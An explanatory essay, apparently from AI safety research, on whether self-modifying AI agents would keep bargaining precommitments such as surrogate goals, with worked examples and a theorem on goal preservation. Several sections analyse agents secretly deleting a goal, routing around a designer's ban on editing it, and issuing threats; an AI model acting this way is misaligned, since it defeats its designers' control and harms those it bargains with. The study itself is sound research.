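# Whether self-modifying AI agents would keep their bargaining commitments

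## What a bargaining commitment is and how a self-modifying agent could drop it

In bargaining, parties who want different things try to settle who gets what. A precommitment is a goal, rule or policy that one party adopts before the bargaining starts, in order to change how the others bargain or to reduce the harm from a failed bargain. People precommit with contracts, laws and reputations they want to keep. An AI agent, meaning a software system that pursues goals with some independence, might precommit by changing itself, for example by adopting a new goal or binding itself to a rule for answering demands. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have proposed several such changes. Under all of these proposals, though, an agent that can rewrite itself to adopt a commitment can presumably rewrite itself again to drop it, and it may want to do so once keeping the commitment seems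 likely to leave it worse off.

### Threats, credibility and failed bargains

In a threat, one agent (the threatener) announces that it will harm another (the target) unless the target gives something up. The threatener usually doesn't want the harm for its own sake. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about a man's business unless he retreats from the local market. If he retreats, he loses the market. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he suffers the advertising and she spends $100 but gains nothing.

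Whether he should worry depends on whether she would really spend the money. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses "credibility" to mean whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. A threat between parties who meet only once has a well-known weakness, which Clifton lays out as a game of three moves. The threatener decides whether to threaten, the target decides whether to give in, and after a refusal the threatener decides whether to carry the threat out. By the last move, carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off and can no longer affect the target's choice. So a threatener that does what is best for itself at each move will back down, and a target that foresees this will refuse. In game theory terms, carrying out the threat is never part of a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies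 that stay in equilibrium from every point of the game onwards.

People do carry out threats, and Clifton gives three explanations. A party with many dealings ahead of it can build a reputation for keeping its word. People also punish unfairness even when this leaves them worse off, as experiments have found with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. The third explanation, which matters most here, is that the threatener may have committed itself, by removing the option of backing down or by making that option worse for itself.

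Either side can benefit from this kind of commitment, and it can also help them avoid conflict, since a party that can bind itself to a settlement is easier to settle with. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats. It adds that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. The same doubt applies if the agent itself can intervene.

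A bargaining failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached. A carried-out threat is the clearest example. Following the political scientist James Fearon, Clifton attributes such failures between rational parties mainly to their inability to commit credibly to a settlement, or to each having private information and a motive to misrepresent it.

Being able to commit does not cure the problem, though, and it can make matters worse. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Even joint commitments may not help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of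 Safe Pareto Improvements*, take the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. They could agree to pick at random who swerves. But if each driver expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will see the agreement as an improvement. (A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.)

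### Three precommitments

The most discussed precommitment is the surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, gives a deliberately silly example. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays. Her original goal is U, a function that scores how good each outcome is for her. She changes her goal to U+V, where V makes her care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can still threaten to kill her (the default threat), but he can also threaten to create the sphere (the surrogate threat). If he makes the surrogate threat and carries it out after Alice refuses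 to pay, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive.

Baumann picked the sphere because such objects hardly ever occur otherwise, so V leaves Alice free to pursue her other goals. V protects her against the worst outcome, but he does not expect it to save her money. Ideally, she would respond to a threat to make the sphere just as she would have responded to a threat to kill her, which includes sometimes paying.

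This works only if Bob believes Alice has the new goal. If he suspects a ruse, he will go back to threatening her life, leaving her no better or worse off than before. Baumann also notes that once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a strong reason to hide this, since revealing it invites threats. She would do better to announce the change before making it.

A refusal to make threats is a precommitment by the potential threatener. They adopt a policy of never threatening harm to extract a concession, even when a threat would benefit them. The rival in the advertising example would have such a policy if she never proposed the campaign, however likely it was to win her the market. This idea gets much less attention than surrogate goals. The closest thing in Clifton's agenda is a version of Chicken in which the cooperative move is not to commit to carrying out threats.

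The remaining precommitment is a fixed concession policy, which is a rule adopted in advance for how likely the agent is to accept each offer or demand. For example, one of DiGiovanni's imaginary negotiators insists on half the prize whatever the other side does. Another familiar policy is never to give in to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this policy harms the threatener, while a surrogate goal does not. Baumann worries that threateners would punish moves that harm them, to discourage others.

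The distinction between a surrogate goal and a concession policy is not sharp. DiGiovanni describes a target that acquires no new goal but is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that is slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. That target deflects threats about as well as Alice does, without caring about platinum.

### Ways for an agent to change itself

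Self-modification includes more than an agent editing its own source code. The simplest kind is editing a goal, as Alice does. An agent may also keep its goals and replace its decision procedure, the method it uses to choose based on its goals and beliefs. For example, it might become updateless, which means that it follows the policy that looked best from its earlier beliefs even after it learns which situation it is in. DiGiovanni counts both kinds of change as commitments.

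Or the agent may leave itself unchanged and train a successor (a later version or a new system) to have the goals it chooses.

An agent may also delegate to another agent with instructions that differ from its own aims. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the land. If both commissions send armies, the war costs each country 3. The parliaments can do better by jointly instructing the commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as war. The commissions then bargain as cautiously as before. If they clash, each commission counts a loss of 3, but each parliament gains 1 by its own values. Surrogate goals also rely on this difference between what the delegate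 counts as a loss and what the principal loses.

An agent can also use any of these routes to drop a commitment. It can delete the goal it added, restore the old decision procedure, train the next successor without the commitment or issue new instructions. A commitment is reflectively stable if an agent able to remove it would choose to keep it. This follows from the definition in Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability*, under which an agent is reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can choose how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that regard.

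Ordinary goals tend to pass this test. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people dead and knows he would kill them if he took it.

An agent can find a commitment acceptable and still drop it when it modifies itself. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that approves any plan with good enough expected results. It will approve building another agent like itself, but it may just as well build one that always seeks the best result, because that plan's expected results are also good enough.

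Stability in this sense also differs from being unable to change. An agent that cannot write to the memory holding its goals will keep a surrogate goal whether or not it wants to. Conversely, Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* describes agents that want to preserve their preferences but lack the skill to modify themselves without disturbing them. Demski's formalism in *Understanding Trust* distinguishes actions that modify the agent from its other actions, so one can ask whether any self-modifying action is available and, separately, whether the agent would choose it.

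The distinction matters in practice because the obvious remedy is to forbid the change. Baumann asks what would go wrong if the agent had a rule against modifying its attitude to the spheres. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky replies that the agent would look for the nearest change that the rule doesn't block. It might change its decision theory to resist extortion, or even end its own existence if the threat of spheres weighed heavily enough. Baumann himself has reservations about making goal changes impossible, because the agent may later discover good reasons for some other change. If Yudkowsky is right, the agent would still have a motive to escape the commitment and would keep looking for ways around the rule. A reflectively stable commitment would give it no such motive.

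### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target holds a resource worth 10 to either side. If the threatener carries out the default threat, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 2. The target concedes in 60% of cases, and the threatener always carries out the threat if the target refuses.

When a threat comes, the target expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. The threatener expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. Refusals account for 40 of the target's expected loss of 46, and nobody benefits from that part.

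If the target has a surrogate goal of equal weight, it minds the sphere exactly as much as it minded the original harm, so its loss under V is 100. The threatener also loses 2 by making the sphere. The target still concedes 60% of the time, so the threatener's expected gain is still 5.2. The target's expected loss falls to 0.6 × 10 = 6 under U, because a sphere does no harm by that measure, but stays at 46 under U+V.

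| Expected result, given a threat | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss, measured by U | 46 | 6 |
| Target's loss, measured by U+V | 46 | 46 |
| Threatener's gain | 5.2 | 5.2 |

If the threatener would lose the same amount by carrying out either threat, it has no reason to prefer one. Clifton's model breaks the tie by making the loss slightly smaller for the surrogate threat. If that loss were 1.9 instead of 2, the threatener here would expect 5.24 from the surrogate threat, and the target would have gained its protection by giving up very little.

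The same numbers also illustrate the other precommitments. A threatener that commits to making no threats gives up 5.2 and spares its target a loss of 46. Under a concession policy, the target concedes with probability p, so a threat is worth 10p − 2(1 − p) to the threatener, which is positive only when p is above one sixth. If the target can credibly commit to conceding with a probability of 10%, a threat is worth −0.8 and the threatener has no reason to make one.

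An agent can seem to lose by keeping a commitment at two moments, one of which comes before any threat. The target with the surrogate goal now cares about U+V, so it expects to lose 46 if a threatener turns up, and 40 of that would come from a sphere that nobody would make for any other purpose. Deleting V seems to remove the 40, and Baumann grants that an agent might want to delete the goal for this reason. How much the deletion would reduce the loss depends on what the threatener does next. If the threatener falls back on the default threat, the expected loss is 46 again, and all of it is now a loss in U. An agent that refuses to make threats faces a similar moment whenever it meets a vulnerable target, since it gives up the 5.2 by keeping its policy.

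The other moment comes after a threat has arrived, say when the threatener has announced that it will make the sphere. By U, the agent loses 10 by handing over the resource and nothing by refusing, so an agent that judged by U would want to remove V immediately. By U+V, the agent loses 100 by refusing, so it would rather concede every time, and refusing 40% of threats begins to look like a mistake. Refusing makes sense only as a policy, because a target that always conceded would be worth 10 to a threatener instead of 5.2 and would presumably attract more threats. The policy of conceding only 10% of the time is even harder to keep. If a threat arrives anyway, following that policy means an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, compared with 10 for conceding.

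A self-modifying threatener might also drop its commitment to always carry out a refused threat, because after the refusal, carrying out the threat lowers its payoff by 2 and gains it nothing.

These sums do not settle what the agent would do, because the value of a surrogate goal depends on the values and beliefs the agent uses to judge it. If the agent judges by U before any threat, the goal is worth 40, the difference between 46 and 6. If it judges by U after a surrogate threat has arrived, honouring the goal can mean giving up 10 to prevent something harmless. If it judges by U+V, the sphere is really bad, and the agent has reason both to guard against it and to regret that anyone knows it cares. People who disagree about whether precommitments would survive self-modification mostly disagree about which of these calculations the agent will make.

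## The view that an agent would delete a surrogate goal

The case for deletion comes from Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which argues that designers should keep an AI well away from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. If an AI's goals fully describe what people value, they also describe what people would find most horrible, so an accident could bring that outcome about or an extortionist could threaten it. As one remedy, Yudkowsky considers adding a goal under which the worst possible thing is a piece of paper bearing one particular long number. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits him with reaching this idea independently of Oesterheld and Baumann, but he rejects it in the article's next paragraph.

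Yudkowsky writes V for people's true values, W for the added term and U for the sum. Here, U is the original goal (the true values), V is the surrogate goal (the aversion to the paper), and the agent pursues U+V.

The paper is a catastrophe under U+V, so the agent has reason to ask what could bring it about. Nobody has any use for such a paper, so it would exist only if an extortionist or a malfunction produced it because it is the worst outcome under U+V. The paper would never appear if the successor's goals didn't mention it, and a future without it is much better under U+V, so the agent builds a successor that cares only about U. Yudkowsky points out that the designers added V by the same reasoning, since they feared that naming the worst outcome under U would help to bring it about. He regards the agent's removal of V as a rare exception to the rule that agents keep their goals, which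 a theorem on self-modification supports for some agent designs.

### Sign errors and extortion

The paper is there to absorb two kinds of disaster, and the argument for deletion works much better for one than for the other.

The first is a sign error. Yudkowsky supposes that in a badly built system, a cosmic ray could flip a single bit and reverse the agent's goals, so that it pursues whatever it used to avoid. With V in place, the reversed agent fills the universe with pieces of paper instead of bringing about the worst outcome under U. Something like this has happened on a small scale. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* quotes OpenAI's account of a coding mistake that reversed the sign of a language model's reward during training. OpenAI had told its human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else.

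Here the case for deletion seems sound. A reversed agent produces the worst outcome it can by its old goals, so if the error occurs, a successor with different goals and the same powers can't do any worse by U+V. If the paper works as a decoy, it is worse by U+V than anything U describes, so deleting V replaces it with something less bad by U+V. By U, that replacement is the disaster the designers were trying to prevent. The agent has little motive to delete V if errors are very rare, though, and it could guard against flipped bits directly, which U and U+V both favour.

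An extortionist, unlike a flipped bit, can look for another way to get what it wants. Nobody would make the paper after the agent deletes the surrogate goal, but the extortionist may go back to threatening U once the threat to make the paper stops working. Whether deletion leaves the agent better off depends on what the extortionist does instead, which Yudkowsky's article doesn't discuss.

### What deletion is worth before a threat

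In the running example, the target concedes 60% of the time and loses 10 when it does. It loses 100 if the threatener carries out the default threat. The figures below are for the case where a threatener will appear but hasn't yet chosen a threat.

| What the target does with V | What the threatener does | Expected loss by U | Expected loss by U+V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it, at a weight of 100 | Makes the surrogate threat | 6 | 46 |
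| Keeps it, at a weight of 105 | Makes the surrogate threat | 6 | 48 |
| Deletes it openly | Returns to the default threat | 46 | 46 |
| Deletes it openly | Gives up | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes it in secret | Makes the surrogate threat | 0 | 100 |

By U+V, open deletion never costs more than keeping V, and it saves at least 46 if the threatener gives up. Any chance of that is reason enough to delete. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues use, where the agent cares equally about both goals, this is the only motive, because a threatener that returns to the default threat leaves the loss at 46. If the designers give V a weight of 105 to attract threats, deletion wins even then, by 2. (That margin is fragile. If the extra weight also makes the target readier to concede, it disappears once the target concedes to about 62% of surrogate threats.)

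Measured by U, keeping the surrogate goal V loses 6 and deleting it openly loses 46, so keeping V is better unless there is at least an 87% chance that the threatener would give up. The designers judge by U, as the agent did when it adopted V, but the agent now judges by U+V when it decides whether to delete V.

The designers could attract threats to the surrogate without giving it more weight. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that their methods could also make the agent give in less often to default threats. Suppose the target concedes to 55% of default threats. The threatener then expects 4.6 from a default threat and 5.2 from a surrogate one. If the target deletes V and the threatener returns to the default threat, the target loses 50.5, so it now does better to keep V, judged by U+V. It could avoid that result by also restoring its old concession rate. Oesterheld and colleagues note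 the drawback that a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, faces an agent whose behaviour has changed for the worse.

Secret deletion reverses the preferences. A successor that judges by U loses nothing when a sphere is made, so it refuses every surrogate threat, and the threatener makes the sphere. Judged by U+V, that is a loss of 100. So an agent that judges by U+V would want to announce the deletion, while one that judges by U would be tempted to hide it. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers the similar option of pretending to have a surrogate goal, and Baumann warns there that the threatener may see through it. In the example, judged by U, hiding the deletion is better than keeping V only if the chance of discovery is below about 13%.

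Open deletion returns the agent to U, and the threatener still expects to gain 5.2 by threatening U. It would give up only if it would lose more than 15 by carrying out the default threat, which would make the threat not worth making. This could easily be true of some threateners, for instance because killing someone is illegal and making a platinum sphere isn't. But such a threatener would have left the agent alone if V had never existed. So the strength of the deletion argument against extortion depends on how many of the expected threats exist only because of V.

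### Replacing one surrogate with another

Baumann's post also describes how an agent that now dreads platinum spheres might be tempted to protect itself from sphere threats by adopting another surrogate goal, involving an object it doesn't yet care about.

This is usually better than deletion. If threats move to the new object, the agent expects to lose 6, whether it judges by U or by U+V. If it openly deletes the surrogate goal and the threatener returns to the default threat, it loses 46 by U+V. Deletion also might not last, because a successor that judges by U has the same reason to adopt a surrogate that its predecessor had, and could choose spheres again.

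After the replacement, however, the agent dreads the new object and has the same motive to replace it. In theory, the loss by U stays at 6 however many times the agent changes surrogates. But a threat to make a sphere is useless against an agent that may stop minding spheres before the threatener can act. A threatener who expects this will look for a target the agent is sure to keep caring about, most obviously U, and the loss by U will return to 46.

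Baumann suggests a variant that avoids both temptations for a while, a dormant surrogate goal that takes effect only when somebody makes a threat. Until then the agent judges by U, and openly removing the trigger would raise its expected loss from 6 to 46. Baumann remarks in a footnote that there seems to be no incentive to remove it at this stage, although the temptation to remove it secretly would remain. The agent would also need to detect threats reliably and tell them apart from offers of mutually beneficial trade, which he thinks is quite difficult.

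### Forbidding the change

Baumann's direct answer to Yudkowsky is that the agent should commit to not modifying its goals again, for example by caring intrinsically about retaining U+V. He isn't sure this is satisfactory, but he doesn't consider the problem insurmountable, and he thinks updateless agents avoid it. For the commitment to hold in the running example even if every threatener would give up after a deletion, the agent would have to assign losing V a disutility of more than 46 for each threat it expects.

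The blunter version, a rule against changing its attitude to spheres, runs into the objection that the agent would take the nearest route the rule leaves open. (The comment that raises this under Baumann's post is unsigned. It is probably Yudkowsky's, because the first comment in the thread offers a remedy from his article as the writer's own preferred solution.)

*Nearest unblocked strategy* describes when to expect this. The agent must be choosing actions by their consequences, so that the reasons for taking the blocked action also favour a close substitute. The domain must be too rich for the designers to list all the substitutes, and they must be unable to state exactly what they want. Banning the centre square in noughts and crosses leaves no near-equivalent, whereas banning an agent from giving people heroin to make them happy leaves many other drugs. Self-modification looks much more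 like the second case, because the rule covers one entry in the agent's goals, but the agent's losses also depend on how it chooses, what it reveals and what it builds.

Some of these routes should worry the designers much more than others. Suppose the agent leaves V alone and changes its decision theory so that it concedes to only 10% of threats, too few to make threatening it worthwhile. If threateners believe in the change, they stop making threats, and the expected loss falls to 0, whether measured by U or by U+V. This evades the rule but protects U better than the surrogate did. However, threateners may not believe the change, or may retaliate.

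The agent might, however, end its own existence to avoid sphere threats. If the default threat is death, with a loss of 100, one expected sphere threat would not make this worthwhile, but three would, because they would mean a loss of 138 by U+V. One commenter suggests choosing a surrogate goal that is about as hard for a threatener to violate as it is to bring about the things the agent disvalues most. The agent would then end its existence roughly only when doing so also fit its real preferences. In the example, three default threats would mean a loss of 138 by U too.

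Another suggestion in the thread is to let the agent change how much it minds spheres relative to everything else, perhaps within fixed limits, while its other preferences keep their relative weights. The agent could then act on the motive without deleting the goal. But it would presumably lower V as far as permitted, so the lower limit would have to be high enough for spheres to remain the better target.

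### Punishment for deleting the goal

Baumann fears that an agent would be punished for moves that harm threateners. That punishment would target U, because an agent that hasn't yet adopted V cares only about U. A reply in the comments extends the worry to deleting the surrogate goal, because threateners may think this unfairly improves the agent's bargaining position.

Deletion does the threatener little harm if it can go back to the default threat, since it still expects a payoff of 5.2. The threatener has a grievance only if it must give up threatening. Deletion saves the agent 46 in that case, so punishment would at least apply where the agent benefits from deletion. If the punishment is the default harm, a 46% chance of it cancels the saving.

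But in the example, a threatener gives up only because it would lose more than 15 by carrying out the default harm, and it would take the same loss by punishing an agent. Punishing therefore makes no sense in a single encounter. It could make sense for a threatener that deals with many agents, if it stopped at least three others from deleting their surrogates, each worth about 5.2 to the threatener. The fear of punishment is thus a very weak reason to keep a surrogate goal when the threatener is one-off, and Baumann himself says it is not a knock-down argument.

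### An event that would happen anyway

Yudkowsky's remedy is to avoid the premise that the event would never happen unless it was named in the agent's goals. He suggests choosing an event that makes no difference to U, but that would otherwise occur at least once in the expected history of the universe. If the agent deleted V, its successor would let the event happen, which is bad by U+V.

Ordinary goals already have this protection. A reader commenting on Arbital's copy of *Separation from hyperexistential risk* points out that the reasons for removing the worst outcomes from an AI's goals would also lead the AI to change those goals itself. If that applied to everything an extortionist could threaten, Alice would have a motive to stop caring about her life. She keeps caring because illness and accidents would threaten it anyway.

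Suppose, for example, that the event would happen once without interference, for a loss of 100 measured by V, and that preventing it means a loss of 1. Suppose also that every threatener would give up if the agent deleted V, which is the case most favourable to deletion. Measured by U+V, the agent would then lose 100 by deleting V. By keeping V, it would lose 1 plus 46 for each expected threat, which comes to 93 for two threats and 139 for three. So the remedy works if threats are rare, but a long enough series of threats restores the motive to delete V. The remedy should work easily for sign errors, where the agent's gain from deletion is multiplied by a tiny probability.

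The event is hard to choose because V must carry enough weight to attract extortionists, yet Yudkowsky wants the agent to spend only a little effort on it and not neglect U. The commenter on Baumann's post resolves this by asking for an event that the agent can fully prevent with little effort. The commenter also wants the event to happen fairly often. That seems wiser than choosing a one-time event, because once the agent has prevented the only natural instance, only threats could cause another, and the original argument for deletion applies again.

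Baumann had wanted the opposite, and chose the sphere for its rarity. But Baumann recognises in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that it is hard to believe an agent has a goal that never calls for any action. Observers learn what an agent values largely from what it does, and an agent that never has to act on its surrogate goal gives them no such evidence. An agent that regularly spends a little effort preventing some otherwise harmless event does. Yudkowsky's remedy could therefore make the surrogate more credible as well as more stable, though it would waste some effort.

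He doesn't recommend a surrogate goal as the main defence. For early systems, he would prefer that designers not write a full description of human values into the AI, particularly the parts about fates worse than death. An AI that avoids all impacts except those its operators have approved would not contain such a description, which could be misused through an error or by an extortionist, so it would have less need of a surrogate goal.

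### When the surrogate becomes the easier target

The problems with V discussed so far arise mostly for an agent that judges by U+V. If circumstances change, keeping V can also do more harm than good as judged by U alone.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* recommends that a surrogate be threatener-neutral, meaning that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive than before. Neutrality depends on facts that can change. In Baumann's example, better mining technology could make platinum spheres easy to produce, or other uses could take up all the platinum. If platinum becomes scarce, threateners return to U and the surrogate stops helping. If it becomes cheap, V attracts threateners who would never have threatened U.

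Suppose one threatener would have made the default threat anyway, and each additional threatener demands something else worth 10. By U, deleting V leaves a loss of 46. Keeping V loses 6 per threatener, a total of 42 with six additional threateners and 48 with seven. With seven or more, deletion is therefore also better by the agent's original goal, and the designers should want the agent to be able to delete V.

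Designers may have to give up neutrality from the start, because they can't be sure which threat a threatener will find more attractive. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who knows privately what it would gain or lose by carrying out each threat. Let θO be this payoff for the default threat and θS the payoff for the surrogate threat. The threatener chooses the surrogate if θS is higher. If T is the harm to the target from the default threat and p is the probability that the threatener carries it out, the surrogate improves the target's expected payoff by

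p · T · P(θS > θO).

When the surrogate threat is cheaper to carry out, the threatener can also hold out for a better deal. Using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement, Baumann puts the target's expected bargaining loss at

α · E[max(θS − θO, 0)] / 2,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. In his example both payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate's average advantage is μ. If μ is 0, the surrogate attracts only half of the threats and the bargaining loss is about 0.28α. If μ is 2, it attracts 92% and the loss is about 1.03α. With the running example's harm of 100 and a 40% chance that the threatener carries it out, the protection is worth 20 in the first case and 37 in the second. By U, that is a cheap improvement. By U+V the protection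 is worth nothing, because a sphere is as bad as the harm it replaces, and the agent can recover the bargaining loss by deleting V.

A much larger concession can be necessary when the threatener is uncertain how much the target cares. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019), the threatener estimates how vulnerable each goal is to threats. If its payoff rises in proportion to vulnerability, the surrogate needs to look only slightly more vulnerable on average than the original goal. A threatener that mainly fears picking a target who barely cares is harder to satisfy. Baumann gives it a payoff of 1 − 1/x, where x is the vulnerability, and assumes that the logarithm of x is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The threatener then picks the surrogate only if μ − σ²/2 is higher for the surrogate than for the original goal.

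If the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly and σ is 1 for the surrogate, the surrogate must look about 2.7 times as vulnerable as the original goal on average. Vulnerability in this model includes more than how much the target cares, but if the designers had to supply the whole increase through V's weight, that weight would have to be about 272 instead of 100. At the same concession rate, an agent that kept V would then lose about 115, measured by U+V. An agent that deleted V would lose 46 even if the threatener always returned to U. So if threateners doubt that a surrogate is genuine, the designers may have to build one that the agent has a much stronger motive to delete.

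To handle changing circumstances, Baumann proposes a "surrogate goal function", which assigns a surrogate to each environment so that threats against the surrogate stay about as attractive as threats against U. If platinum became cheap, for example, Alice would switch to a surrogate involving some other object. The agent would therefore have to be allowed to change its surrogate, under conditions that threateners could predict. A simple ban on editing V would prevent this and leave Alice exposed to every threatener who could afford a sphere.

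## The view that an adopted goal protects itself

A ban on editing V would be unnecessary if the agent had its own reasons to leave V alone. According to a well-known argument, it would, because an agent judges any proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and the change usually looks bad by that standard. So once the agent has adopted U+V, it should defend V as firmly as it defends U.

### Goal-content integrity

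Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. U and U+V are utility functions because they score outcomes. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. While it still loves books, the agent has the same reason to stop the arsonist as Gandhi had to refuse the pill.

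*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom considers preserving goals in a sense more basic than survival, because a software agent can copy itself or switch bodies without losing anything it cares about, provided its goals carry over.

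He limits the argument to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. Agents routinely drop subgoals when they learn something new. If Alice avoids platinum spheres only as a tactic for protecting her life, V is a subgoal, and she will drop it once the tactic does her more harm than good. The argument protects V only if she has come to object to the spheres for their own sake.

Suppose she has, and a threatener now announces that it will make a sphere unless it gets the resource. The agent believes the threat and knows that if it refuses, the threatener will make the sphere, whatever the agent does to its own goals in the meantime. In the running example, the agent has these options.

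| After a surrogate threat | Loss by U | Loss by U+V |
|---|---|---|
| Keep V and concede | 10 | 10 |
| Keep V and refuse | 0 | 100 |
| Delete V and refuse | 0 | 100 |

The original agent, judging by U alone, would delete V, because the successor would refuse to concede and lose nothing. But the agent deciding whether to create that successor judges by U+V. It minds the sphere very much, even though the successor wouldn't, so it keeps V and concedes.

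However, the argument applies only to the goal, not to the policy of refusing 40% of threats. Refusing has no value in itself under U+V, so an agent that reconsiders after the threat will keep V and drop the policy.

### The exceptions

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow that an agent may sometimes want to change its final goals. Omohundro mentions odd utility functions that refer to themselves. For example, if a utility function rewards an agent for the time its stored utility function equals zero, the agent does best by overwriting the stored function. He also thinks an agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and that it doesn't expect to use. He finds a third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting. In a conflict, an agent can give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the agent itself,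 and then reveal this desire as a deterrent.

Bostrom's list also includes storage costs and goals about one's own goals. He adds that an agent might adopt the final goal of honouring its earlier commitments, and let others verify this, to get deals it would otherwise miss. Others may also have preferences about the agent's goals, which gives it a reason to change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.

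A surrogate goal is unusually exposed to the storage exception because Baumann chose an object that would hardly ever come up. If deleting V would not affect which threats the agent receives, then, judged by U+V, V matters only when a surrogate threat arrives, where it makes a difference of 90. If the chance of such a threat is one in 10,000, keeping V is worth 0.009. A single aversion presumably takes little storage, so I don't expect this to decide many cases, but the agent gains much less from keeping V than from keeping a goal it uses every day.

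The exceptions about other agents matter much more here. Adopting a surrogate goal means changing one's goals to influence others, so the agent could only have chosen to adopt V under one of these exceptions. If the behaviour of other agents can justify adding a goal, it may also justify removing it.

### A theorem about self-modification

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turn the argument for goal preservation into a theorem and look for the conditions under which it fails. Their agent interacts with an environment in cycles, each time choosing an action and then receiving a percept, which is what it observes next. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use in the next cycle. An agent that doesn't want to modify itself chooses its current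 one again.

The model lets the agent modify itself in essentially any way at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but it makes the result more reassuring, because an agent with fewer opportunities to do so would have fewer chances to go wrong.

Everitt and colleagues compare agents that differ in how they score an action. For the kind they call realistic, the score is

Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · F(h′, π′)].

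Here h is the history so far, a is the action, and h′ is the history after the action and the next percept. The current utility function is u, and π′ is the policy that the action installs. F is the value, still measured by u, of everything that follows if the agent follows π′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less, and E is the expected value under the agent's beliefs.

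A realistic agent therefore predicts what its successor will do but judges the results by its own present goals. An "ignorant" agent also judges by its present goals, but predicts the future as if its present policy would keep making the choices. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. After the surrogate threat, the three agents would forecast the following losses.

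| Kind of agent | If it keeps V | If it deletes V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 0 | Deletes V |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 10 | 100 | Keeps V |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible score, so it would discard U as well as V. The ignorant agent expects to concede whether or not it deletes V, so it sees no harm in deleting it. If it does, its successor will refuse and the threatener will make the sphere.

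According to the theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function, whatever the agent observes.

The proof is by induction. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy in some later cycle still chooses optimally but installs a successor that would choose badly after some percept. Every percept has a positive probability in the model, so this flaw lowers the expected score. The agent could have taken the same action in the world and installed its first policy instead, which would have given a higher expected score. That contradicts the assumption that it chose optimally, so the successor cannot have the flaw.

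Hibbard showed earlier only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that for realistic agents, all optimal policies make only harmless changes, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

They conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. The theorem about realistic agents establishes the "if" half. The "only if" half rests on what can go wrong with the other two designs. For the ignorant agent, the harm is only a risk, because it has no motive to modify itself in one way rather than another.

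### What the theorem protects

"Harmless" here means harmless by the utility function the agent starts with. If we apply the theorem just after the agent has adopted U+V, it implies that the agent will keep V. But if we apply it earlier, when the agent has only U, it implies that the agent will never adopt V, since a successor with V would give up 10 to prevent a harmless sphere.

This awkward result comes from an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call mainly technical. They assume that the agent's percepts cannot depend on how it has modified itself, which means nobody else can see the modification and react to it. A surrogate goal works only if threateners do see it and react, so the theorem shows that V is safe in a setting where the agent would have had no reason to adopt it. Designers could still have built V in, and the theorem would then apply for as long as no threatener could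 tell whether the agent had deleted it.

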